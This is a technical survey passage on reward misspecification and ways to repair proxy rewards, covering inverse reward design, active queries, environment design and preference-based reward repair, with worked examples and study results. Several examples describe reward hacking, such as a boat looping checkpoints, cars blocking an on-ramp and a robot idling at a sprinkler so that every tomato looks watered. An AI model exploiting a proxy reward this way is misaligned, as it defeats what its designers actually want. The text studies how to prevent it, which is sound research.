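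Inverse reward design can only find a reward among its candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would probably fail in Lavaland if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour. Yellow is red plus green, so a linear reward on these values must give a yellow target the sum of its rewards for red lava and green grass. If lava is worth −10 and grass −0.2, the target would be worth −10.2. Caution does not help if no candidate reward makes the target good and lava bad.

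If the designer notices a missing feature later, the robot can add it to its candidate reward functions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) keeps every earlier proxy together with the environment it was for. When the designer adds a feature, the robot measures it in the behaviour the old proxies produced and repeats the inference with a weight for it included. Old proxies can be informative about a feature they didn't include. For example, if the designer was satisfied with behaviour that often passed close to obstacles, a large penalty for closeness becomes less likely.

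The computation needed for planning is harder to avoid. He and Dragan represent the posterior by a set of sampled rewards, and in each round the robot plans with every sample in every environment it might show the designer. A thousand samples and a hundred environments would require 100,000 plans. This was manageable in their simplified driving simulator because they could use gradients to compute many plans in one batch. They consider it intractable to train an agent by reinforcement learning for each candidate reward, and leave open how to combine reinforcement learning with their method efficiently.

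Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid this extra work by not computing a posterior. They start from a reference policy whose behaviour is known, and assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy on the states and actions that this policy visits. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward with that correlation. The worst reward has a closed-form solution, so they don't need to plan separately for each candidate reward.

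If both rewards are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the new policy's advantage over it in true reward is at least

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

provided that the new policy stays within the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Here χ² measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each of these. Suppose r = 0.7 and the new policy scores 1 on the proxy. If χ² = 1.5, it is certain to beat the reference policy by about 0.2. If χ² = 4, the guarantee is worthless, because the policy could be worse by about 0.5.

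The correlation does not constrain the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. This is the lava argument with the reference policy in place of the designer's training environment, but it is even more cautious because the possible rewards have no lower limit.

Liu and colleagues trained neural-network policies in five environments, including traffic control, a pandemic simulation and language-model training. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and they remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is less impressive than it sounds because their method optimises worst-case return. In a broader test over many sampled rewards in the traffic and pandemic simulations, their main method gave a higher average return and less variation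 than the earlier one for a wide range of correlations.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version that considers only rewards that are linear in known features. It shows which feature weights would hurt a policy most, which could help a designer revise the proxy. However, it lost much of its advantage when the true reward included other features. The method also needs a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose one. They picked the value that gave the best worst-case return for each environment.

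### Whether real designers fit the model

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy worked reasonably well in training. The way people write rewards gives this assumption some support. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight author groups who described how they designed rewards for self-driving cars had chosen a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained policy satisfied them. Someone who works this way stops when the behaviour looks good in training, even if the same weights would produce bad behaviour elsewhere.

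In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning. Each wrote a reward function for an agent that was meant to spend as little time hungry as possible. Food and water were in different corners of a small grid, and the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

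With the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards made the right policy optimal, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, since many rewards worked in one layout and failed in another. But five people wrote rewards that failed even in the easier layout, although they had trained agents with them and were competing for a bonus. Given one of these rewards, the robot would learn from behaviour that the designer did not want.

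Most participants also made the same kind of error, whereas the model assumes that errors are independent. They (83%) judged how good each state was on its own, without considering how reward adds up over time. One participant gave the agent 0.3 for every step it was hungry but not thirsty, since that is better than being thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy was to stay by the water and drink forever. If an agent did this in the training environment, inverse reward design would count it as evidence that the designer wanted an agent that drinks forever. A larger β would make the robot more confident of this.

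More proxies from the same person may not correct such an error. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* has the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward. Under that assumption, if each of five proxies makes a wrong reward three times as likely as the right one, the robot favours the wrong reward by 243 to 1, even though the evidence is hardly stronger than 3 to 1 if one misconception explains all five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and suggest modelling systematic biases.

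The robot also needs to know how the designer's agent behaved. In experiments by Booth and colleagues, one reward function produced a total score of 232,055 with one learning algorithm (DDQN) and 107 with another (A2C). Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. A designer who tunes a proxy by watching one algorithm may therefore approve behaviour quite unlike the proxy's best policy. If the robot computes $\tilde\phi$ by planning perfectly, it learns from behaviour that the designer never saw. It could instead use recordings of the trained agents that she watched and approved, if anyone kept them.

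## Getting more evidence from the designer

When a designer approves a proxy reward, the robot learns which behaviour she liked best in one environment, but little about how she would rank the other behaviours. It can learn more by asking her about rewards she did not write and environments she did not think of.

### Choosing among a few reward functions

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues proposed in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that the designer repeatedly pick the best reward function from a small set. Their example is a flight-shopping assistant. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. Suppose the training environment offers these three flights:

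| Price | Stops | Overnight | True return for Alice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 | 1 | Yes | −14 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | −13 |

The designer's first proxy subtracts 1 per dollar, and the assistant buys the $6 flight. She then also subtracts 5 per stop, and the assistant buys the $7 flight. She thinks the proxy is finished, but she has forgotten about overnight flights. The assistant would choose a nonstop overnight flight for $5 over a nonstop daytime one for $7, although she would prefer the daytime flight.

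Ordinary inverse reward design provides almost no information about this gap. Suppose the assistant already knows how Alice feels about prices and stops, and thinks it 50% likely that she minds overnight flights. The $7 flight is the best of the three whether or not she minds them, so with β = 1 and one possible proxy per flight, her choice of proxy only lowers that probability to 49%.

The assistant now offers Alice two rewards, neither of which penalises stops. One subtracts only the price and leads to the $6 flight. The other also subtracts 3 for an overnight flight and leads to the $8 one. Alice wants neither flight, but she has to pick the better reward. She would pick the second 73% of the time if she minds overnight flights and 12% of the time if she doesn't. If the assistant starts out 50% sure that she minds them and she picks the second, it becomes 86% sure.

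To choose the set, the assistant calculates how much information it expects from her answer w about the true reward r*:

$$I = H[w] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H[w \mid r^*]\big]$$

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the assistant knew exactly what Alice wanted. The question above gives about 0.3 bits of information. A choice between rewards that lead to the $6 and $7 flights would give no information here, because both flights are overnight.

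Small sets also reduce the computation needed for inference, because the normalising constant sums only over the rewards in the set and the assistant can plan for a pool of proxies before it asks anything. Mindermann and colleagues also tried feature queries, in which the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest, for example with sliders.

They tested the method on simulated designers, in a choice among 100 flights and in a gridworld with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After each of 20 questions, they measured how well the robot did in new environments. Even randomly chosen small sets did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Large sets were better for the first question because they quickly reveal the best behaviour in training, but learning more requires comparing worse options. Choosing the sets expected to give the most information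 helped further, especially in later questions.

Even when the true reward was quadratic in the features, the robot could infer it from simple questions that asked the designer to choose between linear rewards, as long as its candidates included quadratic rewards. When the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but did badly in new environments.

The simulated designers answered exactly as the robot's model assumed, and their answers did not get worse when the sets grew. This may not hold for real designers. The method also can't solve the lava problem, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge, because no choice between behaviours in a world without lava reveals how bad lava is.

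*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a way to ask about such a feature without an environment. Language models propose features, and the designer is then asked for preferences between imagined totals of those features. A question might compare few critical Covid cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. In simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving, the resulting rewards agreed with the true ones more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly from a task description. But the answers came from a known reward function or a language model, so it is unclear how well people can judge totals alone, some of which may be physically impossible. The method also can't ask about lava unless someone has thought of it as a feature.

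### One reward function per environment

Designers usually tune a single reward until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan suggested in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* that they write a separate proxy for each environment instead. The robot treats each proxy as evidence and multiplies the likelihoods:

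$$P(w \mid \text{all proxies}) \propto P(w) \times P(\text{proxy for } A \mid w, A) \times P(\text{proxy for } B \mid w, B) \times \dots$$

Suppose every step costs 1 and each grass cell costs an extra 0, 1 or 4, with all three equally likely at first. In environment A, the robot can cross three cells of grass or take five steps over dirt, and the engineer writes a proxy that leads it over dirt. In environment B, the way over dirt takes nine steps, and her proxy leads the robot over the grass. With β = 1 and one possible proxy per route, the probabilities are:

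| Extra cost of grass | After A alone | After B alone | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6% | 51% | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 49% | 85% |
| 4 | 54% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The proxy for environment A suggests that the true penalty for grass is above zero, and the proxy for environment B suggests that it is small. The designer might write a penalty of 10 for A and 0 for B, and each would fail in the other environment. The robot can still combine contradictory proxies like these because it only considers the behaviour that each produces in the environment she wrote it for.

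Ratner and colleagues tested this on people recruited online, 30 in gridworlds and 60 with a simulated robot arm moving around a person and a vase. Participants set the weights with sliders, both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. On average across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time, scored 84.6% higher on participants' ratings of ease of use, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Treating the proxies as evidence could account for part of the lower regret, but separate design still had significantly lower regret when Ratner and colleagues treated the joint reward as evidence too.

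The advantage was smaller in further gridworld studies with more varied environments, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret on average. It shrank in several cases:

- When few rewards produced the right behaviour in each environment, the improvement in regret was no longer significant. Each environment was then almost as hard to design for as the whole set.
- When each environment contained only two of the five terrains, or all five, the two methods did about equally well. Two terrains made the trade-offs trivial, and five meant that people had to set every weight every time. Separate design did best with three or four.
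- With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the difference in time was not significant, although separate design still led to lower regret and people still found it easier.

The experimenters showed people the desired trajectory and asked them to reproduce it. The studies therefore show that separate design helps people turn known behaviour into weights, but they don't test whether it helps people work out what they want.

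### Proposing environments that could expose a flaw

Both methods depend on which environments the designer thinks of. In assisted reward design, He and Dragan have the robot propose the next one. It looks for the environment M where a new proxy would reduce its uncertainty most:

$$f(M) = H[w] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[H[w \mid \tilde w, M]\big]$$

The robot proposes an environment. The designer watches how the robot behaves there under her current reward, then revises that reward or writes a separate one for that environment. The robot updates its beliefs and proposes another environment.

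In the grass example, suppose the robot has seen only the proxy for environment A. Environment B, with its nine-step detour, is worth about 0.87 bits. An environment with a 20-step detour is worth less than 0.01 bits, because crossing the grass is better there under all three possible costs.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that merges into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared it with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the robot's regret fell faster under their method than under either alternative (p < 0.05). Crowded roads were often less useful than they looked because earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with them. A nearly empty road with two other cars was more revealing, since the current reward led to a crash there.

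He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. There was no known true reward, so they counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations. But some of the behaviour that the experts rated worst, such as narrowly missing another car, broke none of the seven rules. A search for rule violations, which He and Dragan say is common in industry, would have missed these cases.

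This could solve the lava problem if lava is among the things the robot can place in an environment. But the robot can only choose from the environments available during development, and He and Dragan warn that failures may still occur if deployment differs drastically from them.

A robot can also ask for demonstrations in the environments it proposes. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pick the environment T in which even the best policy for the robot's current beliefs has the highest expected regret:

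$$\max_{T}\, \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

Here V is expected return, and V* is the expected return of a policy designed for reward R. After receiving the proxy for environment A, a robot in B would do best to go over dirt, with an expected regret of about 1.6. If B had the 20-step detour instead, the regret would be zero. This criterion ignores uncertainty that does not affect behaviour, whereas an information criterion may select questions about it. In one of their examples, a person walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze. Repeating the same maze would never reveal the other two goals, but three chosen mazes revealed all the goals and most of the lava.

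Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, choose both the environment and the two trajectories that a person compares. Their program samples several plausible rewards, plans the best trajectory for each, and searches for an environment where comparing two of these trajectories would be most informative. They told 25 people what to prefer, such as keeping a robot arm away from electronics, and asked each person six questions per task. The median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97 in a tabletop task and 0.78 in navigation, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments. The tabletop difference was not statistically significant. People also found the designed questions easier to answer.

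### When the designer is wrong about the world

So far the designer may have overlooked things, but she has understood the environments she designed for. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) considers a designer who is wrong about how the environment works. In its example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer wants the safe state but mixes up the switches, so she rewards pressing the one that leads to the unsafe state.

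Mechergui and Sreedharan define misspecification in terms of the designer's expectations about which states the robot will visit and how often. The designer considers a reward correct if every policy she thinks the robot might choose meets those expectations in the world as she imagines it. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the real world violates any of her expectations.

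Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that there may be no reward that both works and seems right to the designer. She will accept a reward only if it favours the switch she believes is safe. That switch actually leads to the unsafe state, so every reward she accepts fails. They conclude that this rules out inverse reward design, which they describe as looking for one reward that fits both the intended and the actual environment.

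Their own method looks for her expectations instead. It assumes that some unknown states are forbidden, that others are goals the robot must visit, and that the robot knows what the designer believes about the environment. The method has three steps:

1. The robot finds the best policies for her reward in the world as she imagines it. She accepted those policies, so a state that any of them visits can't be forbidden, and a state that any of them avoids can't be a goal. States that none of them visit are possibly forbidden, and states that all of them visit are possible goals.
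2. The robot looks for a policy in the real world that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state.
3. If there is no such policy, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict, for example whether it really has to avoid a certain cell. It then updates the two sets and tries again.

The second step is a linear program. Its variables x(s, a) say how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less, and a slack variable d measures how far the policy violates each requirement:

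$$\min \sum_s d_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) = d_s \text{ if } s \text{ is possibly forbidden}, \qquad \sum_a x(s,a) + d_s \ge \epsilon \text{ if } s \text{ is a possible goal}$$

Further constraints keep x consistent with the real environment. Because ε is a small positive number, the robot must visit each possible goal. The published program has 0 instead of ε, presumably by mistake, since every policy would then satisfy the requirement. The robot should ask about the states where d is positive. In the two-switch example, the robot doesn't need to ask anything, because pressing the other switch reaches the safe state and avoids the unsafe one.

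Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of gridworld in which the designer had a false belief, such as not knowing about a moving walkway. The table shows averages for the largest grid of each kind. The last column shows a baseline, which they call a modified form of inverse reward design.

| Gridworld | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
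| Walkway, 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddles, 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Their method never returns a policy that violates an expectation, provided its assumptions hold. An earlier method for asking about side effects solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

A defender of inverse reward design can object to the comparison because the baseline computes no posterior. It gives every possible goal a high reward and every possibly forbidden state a negative one, then plans with that single reward. It also can't ask questions, while the other method got correct answers from the simulation. The results show that asking helps, but they provide little evidence about inverse reward design.

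The defender can also answer the theoretical argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the training environment as the one in which the designer believes the robot will act, so the robot can use her false beliefs about it. Suppose that β = 1 and that the robot thinks she is equally likely to want either end state, with the one she wants worth 3 to her and the other 0. If the robot interprets her proxy using her beliefs about the wiring, it becomes 95% sure that she wants the safe state and presses the correct switch, whereas using the real wiring would make it 95% sure that she wants the unsafe one. Inverse reward design requires only that the inferred reward capture what she wants, not that she approve of what the robot then does.

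The switch example also depends on whether rewards are attached to actions or to states. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach them to actions, and the robot takes no action in the end states, so the designer can't reward it for being in the safe state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attach rewards to states, which would let her give the safe state a reward of 1. That reward would look right to her and would also work.

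That deals with the example but not with the theorem. Suppose she wants a robot to visit both the kitchen and the office, which are connected by a one-way door. She believes the door opens from the kitchen into the office, so the robot should start in the kitchen and end up staying in the office. In fact the door opens the other way. In her imagined world, the two possible routes differ only in the first room, so a reward that depends only on the current room works only if the kitchen is worth more than the office. In the real world, it works only if the office is worth more. A reward for having visited both rooms would work in both worlds, but only if the state included a record of past visits. Whether one reward can work in both worlds therefore depends partly on what information the reward function can use.

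Both approaches require knowledge of the designer's beliefs, which Mechergui and Sreedharan assume the robot has. Their guarantee also requires her reward to produce the right behaviour in the world she imagines. Booth and colleagues' study included a reward that made a hungry agent drink forever. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method would infer from this reward that the food is not a goal and that the agent should possibly avoid it. It would never query the designer about this, because the agent can easily stay away from the food.

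*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up co-written by Sreedharan, drops the assumption that the robot knows exactly what the person believes. Instead, the robot has a set of beliefs the person might hold. In the paper's example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to an art museum and expects to pass through the city centre on the way. The tourist may also want to pass through the centre, but never mentions it because it seems inevitable.

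For each possible set of beliefs, the robot finds the bottlenecks, which are states that every route to the goal would pass through. Any of these could be an unstated subgoal. If the robot can visit them all on the way to the goal, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it chooses questions to minimise the expected burden of asking them, and stops when it has a route that is certain to include every real subgoal or knows that none exists. The tourist only has to recognise a subgoal when the robot asks about it, not list them all in advance.

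## Correcting a written reward function with preference comparisons

A person who can't say which part of a reward function is wrong can often still tell which of two trajectories is better. Learning a whole reward function from such preference comparisons usually takes many of them. But if someone has already written a proxy reward, the comparisons are only needed to learn the correction g in $r = \hat r_{\text{proxy}} + g$. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first posted their method for learning g, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), in October 2025.

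### When a correction needs less data

For any proxy, the true reward equals the proxy plus some correction, so splitting the reward this way saves data only if the correction is simpler than the whole reward. Suppose the true reward depends on 20 features, and the designer weighted 19 correctly but forgot the last. Learning the reward from scratch means finding all 20 weights, while the correction involves only one. Because the missing feature isn't known in advance, the learner should start with a correction of zero and change it only where the comparisons require.

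This also means the proxy has to contain some information about the task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the proxy with a randomly initialised neural network, PBRR did not reach near-optimal behaviour even in a small gridworld. They suggest learning the reward from scratch in such cases.

The scale of the proxy matters too, because PBRR learns a correction from comparisons and adds it to numbers that a designer chose for other reasons. If the designer had multiplied every number by 100, the proxy would lead to the same behaviour, but the learner would predict that people are almost certain of their preferences even when the options differ only slightly.

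### Lowering the rejected trajectory

Suppose a proxy for a boat race rewards passing checkpoints. A boat that loops through the same checkpoints forever gets a return of 10, and one that finishes the race gets 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the predicted chance that someone prefers the finishing boat is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007, but nearly everyone prefers it. Adding a correction of −8 to the looping boat's return lowers it to 2 and raises the predicted chance to 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95.

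A correction of +8 to finishing would also give 0.95, so the comparison can't tell the learner which to choose. The choice matters for behaviour that nobody has compared yet. Say the finishing boat was slow, and there is also a faster way to finish:

| Route | True return | Proxy | Looping lowered by 8 | Slow finish raised by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looping | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Slow finish | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
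| Fast finish | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the learner lowers the reward for looping, the boat switches to the fast finish, even though no comparison included it. If the learner instead raises the reward for the slow finish, the boat takes the slow finish.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that lowering is usually right because most known cases of reward hacking come from over-optimistic proxies, which give too much reward to something bad. They build this into a loss with three terms:

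$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

D⁺ contains the comparisons in which the original proxy ranks the two trajectories the same way the person did, and D⁻ contains the rest. g(τ) is the total correction along a trajectory τ.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss for learning from comparisons, the negative log-probability of the person's answers under the repaired reward. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, presumably by mistake.)
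- The λ₁ term discourages any correction to trajectories that the proxy already ranks correctly.
- The λ₂ term discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory when the proxy ranks the pair wrongly. Raising the finishing boat by 8 would cost 64λ₂, while lowering the looping boat by 8 costs nothing.

The λ₂ term also helps to locate the error. Both boats leave the harbour the same way, so lowering the reward for leaving the harbour would also change the finishing boat's total. The loss is lower when the correction applies to steps that only the looping boat takes.

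These penalties could do harm if the proxy undervalues good behaviour, so their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink as data come in. Both equal 10 divided by the number of comparisons in D⁺. While these weights are large, wrong answers can delay the repair. If someone picks the looping boat by mistake, that comparison goes into D⁺, and the penalties then discourage changing either boat's reward. In the small gridworld, slightly noisier answers made no difference. Performance fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise, which meant that a simulated person who had judged a pair correctly 90% of the time now did so only 75% of the time.

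### Comparing the trained policy with a reference policy

The loss is only useful if the comparisons include the behaviour that the proxy overrates. PBRR finds this behaviour by training on the proxy and seeing what happens. It also needs a reference policy, such as an older controller or one that imitates a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
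3. Ask for a comparison between every trajectory of the one and every trajectory of the other.
4. Fit g again, using all the comparisons so far.

If the reference policy in the boat race finishes slowly, the first round compares it with looping. This one comparison leads the boat to the fast finish. With 100 possible routes, a learner that compared random pairs would need about 50 comparisons on average to get one that included looping.

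The same procedure can stop too early. Suppose a fourth route has a true return of 12, but the proxy gives it only 4. After the repair, the boat takes the fast finish, and people prefer it to the slow one. The proxy already ranks them the same way, so it isn't changed, and the boat never tries the fourth route. For such cases, PBRR has an optional step that compares the policies for which uncertainty is highest, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because it is intractable in complex environments.

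### Results in four simulations

They tested PBRR on four tasks where training on the proxy produces clearly bad behaviour:

| Task | What training on the proxy leads to | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low, because the proxy omits their political cost | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Cheap treatment that harms the patient | Imitates a simple insulin controller | 1,521 |
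| Traffic | Cars block the on-ramp to keep average speed high | Imitates a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomato gridworld | The robot stays at a sprinkler, from which all tomatoes look watered | Waters only a few tomatoes | 361 |

A program simulated every human answer by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model, using the true reward. At one minute per comparison, a person would need 104 hours to compare the 6,241 pairs in a single round of the pandemic task. However, those pairs come from only 158 trajectories, so ranking or scoring the trajectories instead would be much less work.

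Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five alternatives. The first learns a reward from scratch with a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, and asks about the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. The second trains a policy on the unrepaired proxy but penalises it for departing from the reference. The third learns a correction with the ordinary preference loss, as Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues proposed in *Residual Reward Models* (2025). The other two add the second method's penalty to the first and third methods.

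In the main results, averaged over three random seeds, PBRR did better than all five after two rounds in every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. Its final performance matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and its policies always outperformed the reference. A rerun with nine seeds, mostly for fewer rounds, confirmed this pattern. PBRR was significantly better than each comparison-based alternative in at least one round in every task but traffic, and none was significantly better than PBRR once PBRR had received any comparisons.

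The alternatives' performance was also less stable and sometimes fell as they received more comparisons. In the gridworld, after about 1,800 comparisons, the reward function learned from scratch rewarded the robot for standing on a tomato cell. The robot therefore watered one tomato and stayed there, even though the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. A designer without access to the true reward would find it hard to know when to stop such a method.

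Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the network sizes and learning rates using trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward, which a real designer would not have. This may make all the methods that learn from comparisons look better than they would in practice.

### Which parts of the method matter

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced PBRR's loss with the ordinary one, PBRR became less stable and reached lower returns in all four tasks. In the gridworld, the ordinary loss raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the robot copied that policy and ignored the other tomatoes, like the boat that settles for a slow finish. Other methods that learn a correction still didn't match PBRR when given its loss, except in traffic, so the choice of comparisons matters too.

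In the pandemic task, removing the λ₁ penalty hurt PBRR more than removing the λ₂ penalty, and the reverse was true in the glucose task. In the other two tasks, PBRR could do without either one.

The reference policy can be poor, as performance hardly changed even with a randomly initialised one. Its usefulness seems to come from visiting different states from the trained policy. When half of the comparisons were instead between two trajectories of the trained policy, performance fell early in the gridworld and pandemic tasks and later in the glucose task. The pandemic policy eventually did better than with standard PBRR, however.

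Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested proxies that were meant to be too pessimistic. PBRR took one round to repair a traffic proxy that gave no reward for speed. It needed more comparisons than before to repair a gridworld proxy that punished the robot for visiting some of the tomatoes, but it eventually reached near-optimal behaviour. The pandemic test is less informative because its proxy is still optimistic by the paper's definition, since reducing the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth raises the reward.

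A repaired reward can also fail when a new policy trains on it for longer than the policies used in the repair. New policies trained from different random seeds on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. Much longer training improved the pandemic policy further but made the glucose policy worse. The glucose reward therefore still had an error that a better optimiser could exploit, which PBRR had not corrected because its own policies hadn't trained for long enough to reveal it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training the final policy for only as many steps as during the repair, which avoids the problem without correcting the error.

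### What the guarantees cover

The paper contains two kinds of guarantee, for different versions of PBRR. Its regret bounds limit the total true return the compared policies lose, relative to the best policy, over T rounds. They assume that a trajectory's return is linear in known features and that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. One bound requires known transition probabilities, and the other allows the learner to estimate them in a finite environment. Both bounds grow roughly with √T, so with 100 times as many rounds, the limit on average loss per round falls to about a tenth.

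These bounds hold only with the optional exploration step, which a constant C₁ controls. The method compares the current policy with the reference only if C₁ times the uncertainty about that pair exceeds the uncertainty about every other pair of policies that could still be best. When C₁ = 1, it always picks the most uncertain pair, like an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues (2023). With a larger C₁, the method uses the reference more often, and the bounds grow in proportion to C₁.

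The main experiments set C₁ to 0, which skips this step, so the regret bounds do not cover them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the version the bounds cover in three random environments with six states each, and its total loss grew more slowly than √T. But they had to greatly reduce the theorem's margin of uncertainty, because the original margin never let the method rule out any policy.

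The other guarantee is that, when C₁ = 0, a trained policy that is the same in two successive rounds earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. By then, the learner has compared all of the policy's trajectories with all of the reference's. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so that reward ranks the policy's trajectories at least as high as the reference's. The theorem assumes that the repaired reward agrees with people's answer to every comparison, so people must also have ranked the policy's trajectories at least as high.

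This guarantee covers the algorithm that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested, as they say, but it assumes noiseless answers based on how far each trajectory's actions fall short of the best ones. Their experiments used noisy answers based on total reward. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop changing or that it will be the best one. In the boat race, it guarantees only that the boat will do no worse than the slow finish. With a random reference policy, it guarantees almost nothing, even though PBRR worked well with one.

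### Residual reward models

Cao and colleagues developed residual reward models to teach robots with fewer comparisons, when the written reward is incomplete but points in a useful direction. They call the written reward the prior. It can come from a person, a language model or inverse reinforcement learning, and a neural network learns what to add to it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

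The network also receives the prior's value as an input, and its output always lies between −1 and 1. This limit keeps the correction small without PBRR's penalties, but it could be a problem for rare, large errors. To keep the prior on a similar scale, Cao and colleagues divide it by its standard deviation if that is above 1. Suppose a prior wrongly gives 10 points on one step in every 100 and nothing otherwise. Its standard deviation is just under 1, so the bonus stays at 10, and the network can remove only 1 point on that step. It would have to subtract the other 9 points from nearby steps.

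Adding a correction worked much better than learning a reward from demonstrations and then adjusting the same network with comparisons. In a simulated button-pressing task, adjusting the network plateaued at a 20% success rate, while adding a correction reached 100% with the same demonstrations.

Across eight simulated tasks, robots with a prior generally learned faster than those that used PEBBLE, a standard method that relies on comparisons alone. The prior helped most when data were scarce. When Cao and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons per session from 50 to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while robots with a prior written by a person or a language model still succeeded at least 85% of the time. A prior also protected against wrong answers. The table shows success rates at pressing the button, where the first column is for a different comparison-only method, MRN:

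| Share of wrong answers | Comparisons only | Hand-written prior | Language-model prior | Prior from demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 16% | 99% | 91% | 47% |
| 15% | 2% | 46% | 49% | 29% |

More surprisingly, the robot still reached 100% when the prior was the exact negative of a sensible one. A negated reward contains the same information as the original, and the network can learn to reverse it because it takes the prior's value as an input. Priors made of random numbers also did little harm. Fresh random numbers would tend to average out over a trajectory, whereas the random proxy on which PBRR failed was a fixed network that consistently favoured arbitrary states.

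Unlike PBRR, this method was tested with people, in a small study. Five volunteers answered 400 questions about a robot opening a window, and the robot trained with a prior learned faster and succeeded more often than the one trained with PEBBLE. The volunteers were also shown each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so their answers may not reflect their judgement alone. Cao and colleagues then moved policies trained in simulation, with simulated answers, to a real robot arm. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95% of attempts with a prior and never with PEBBLE. On the easier task of pushing the block, it succeeded in 95% of attempts with a prior and 90% with PEBBLE.

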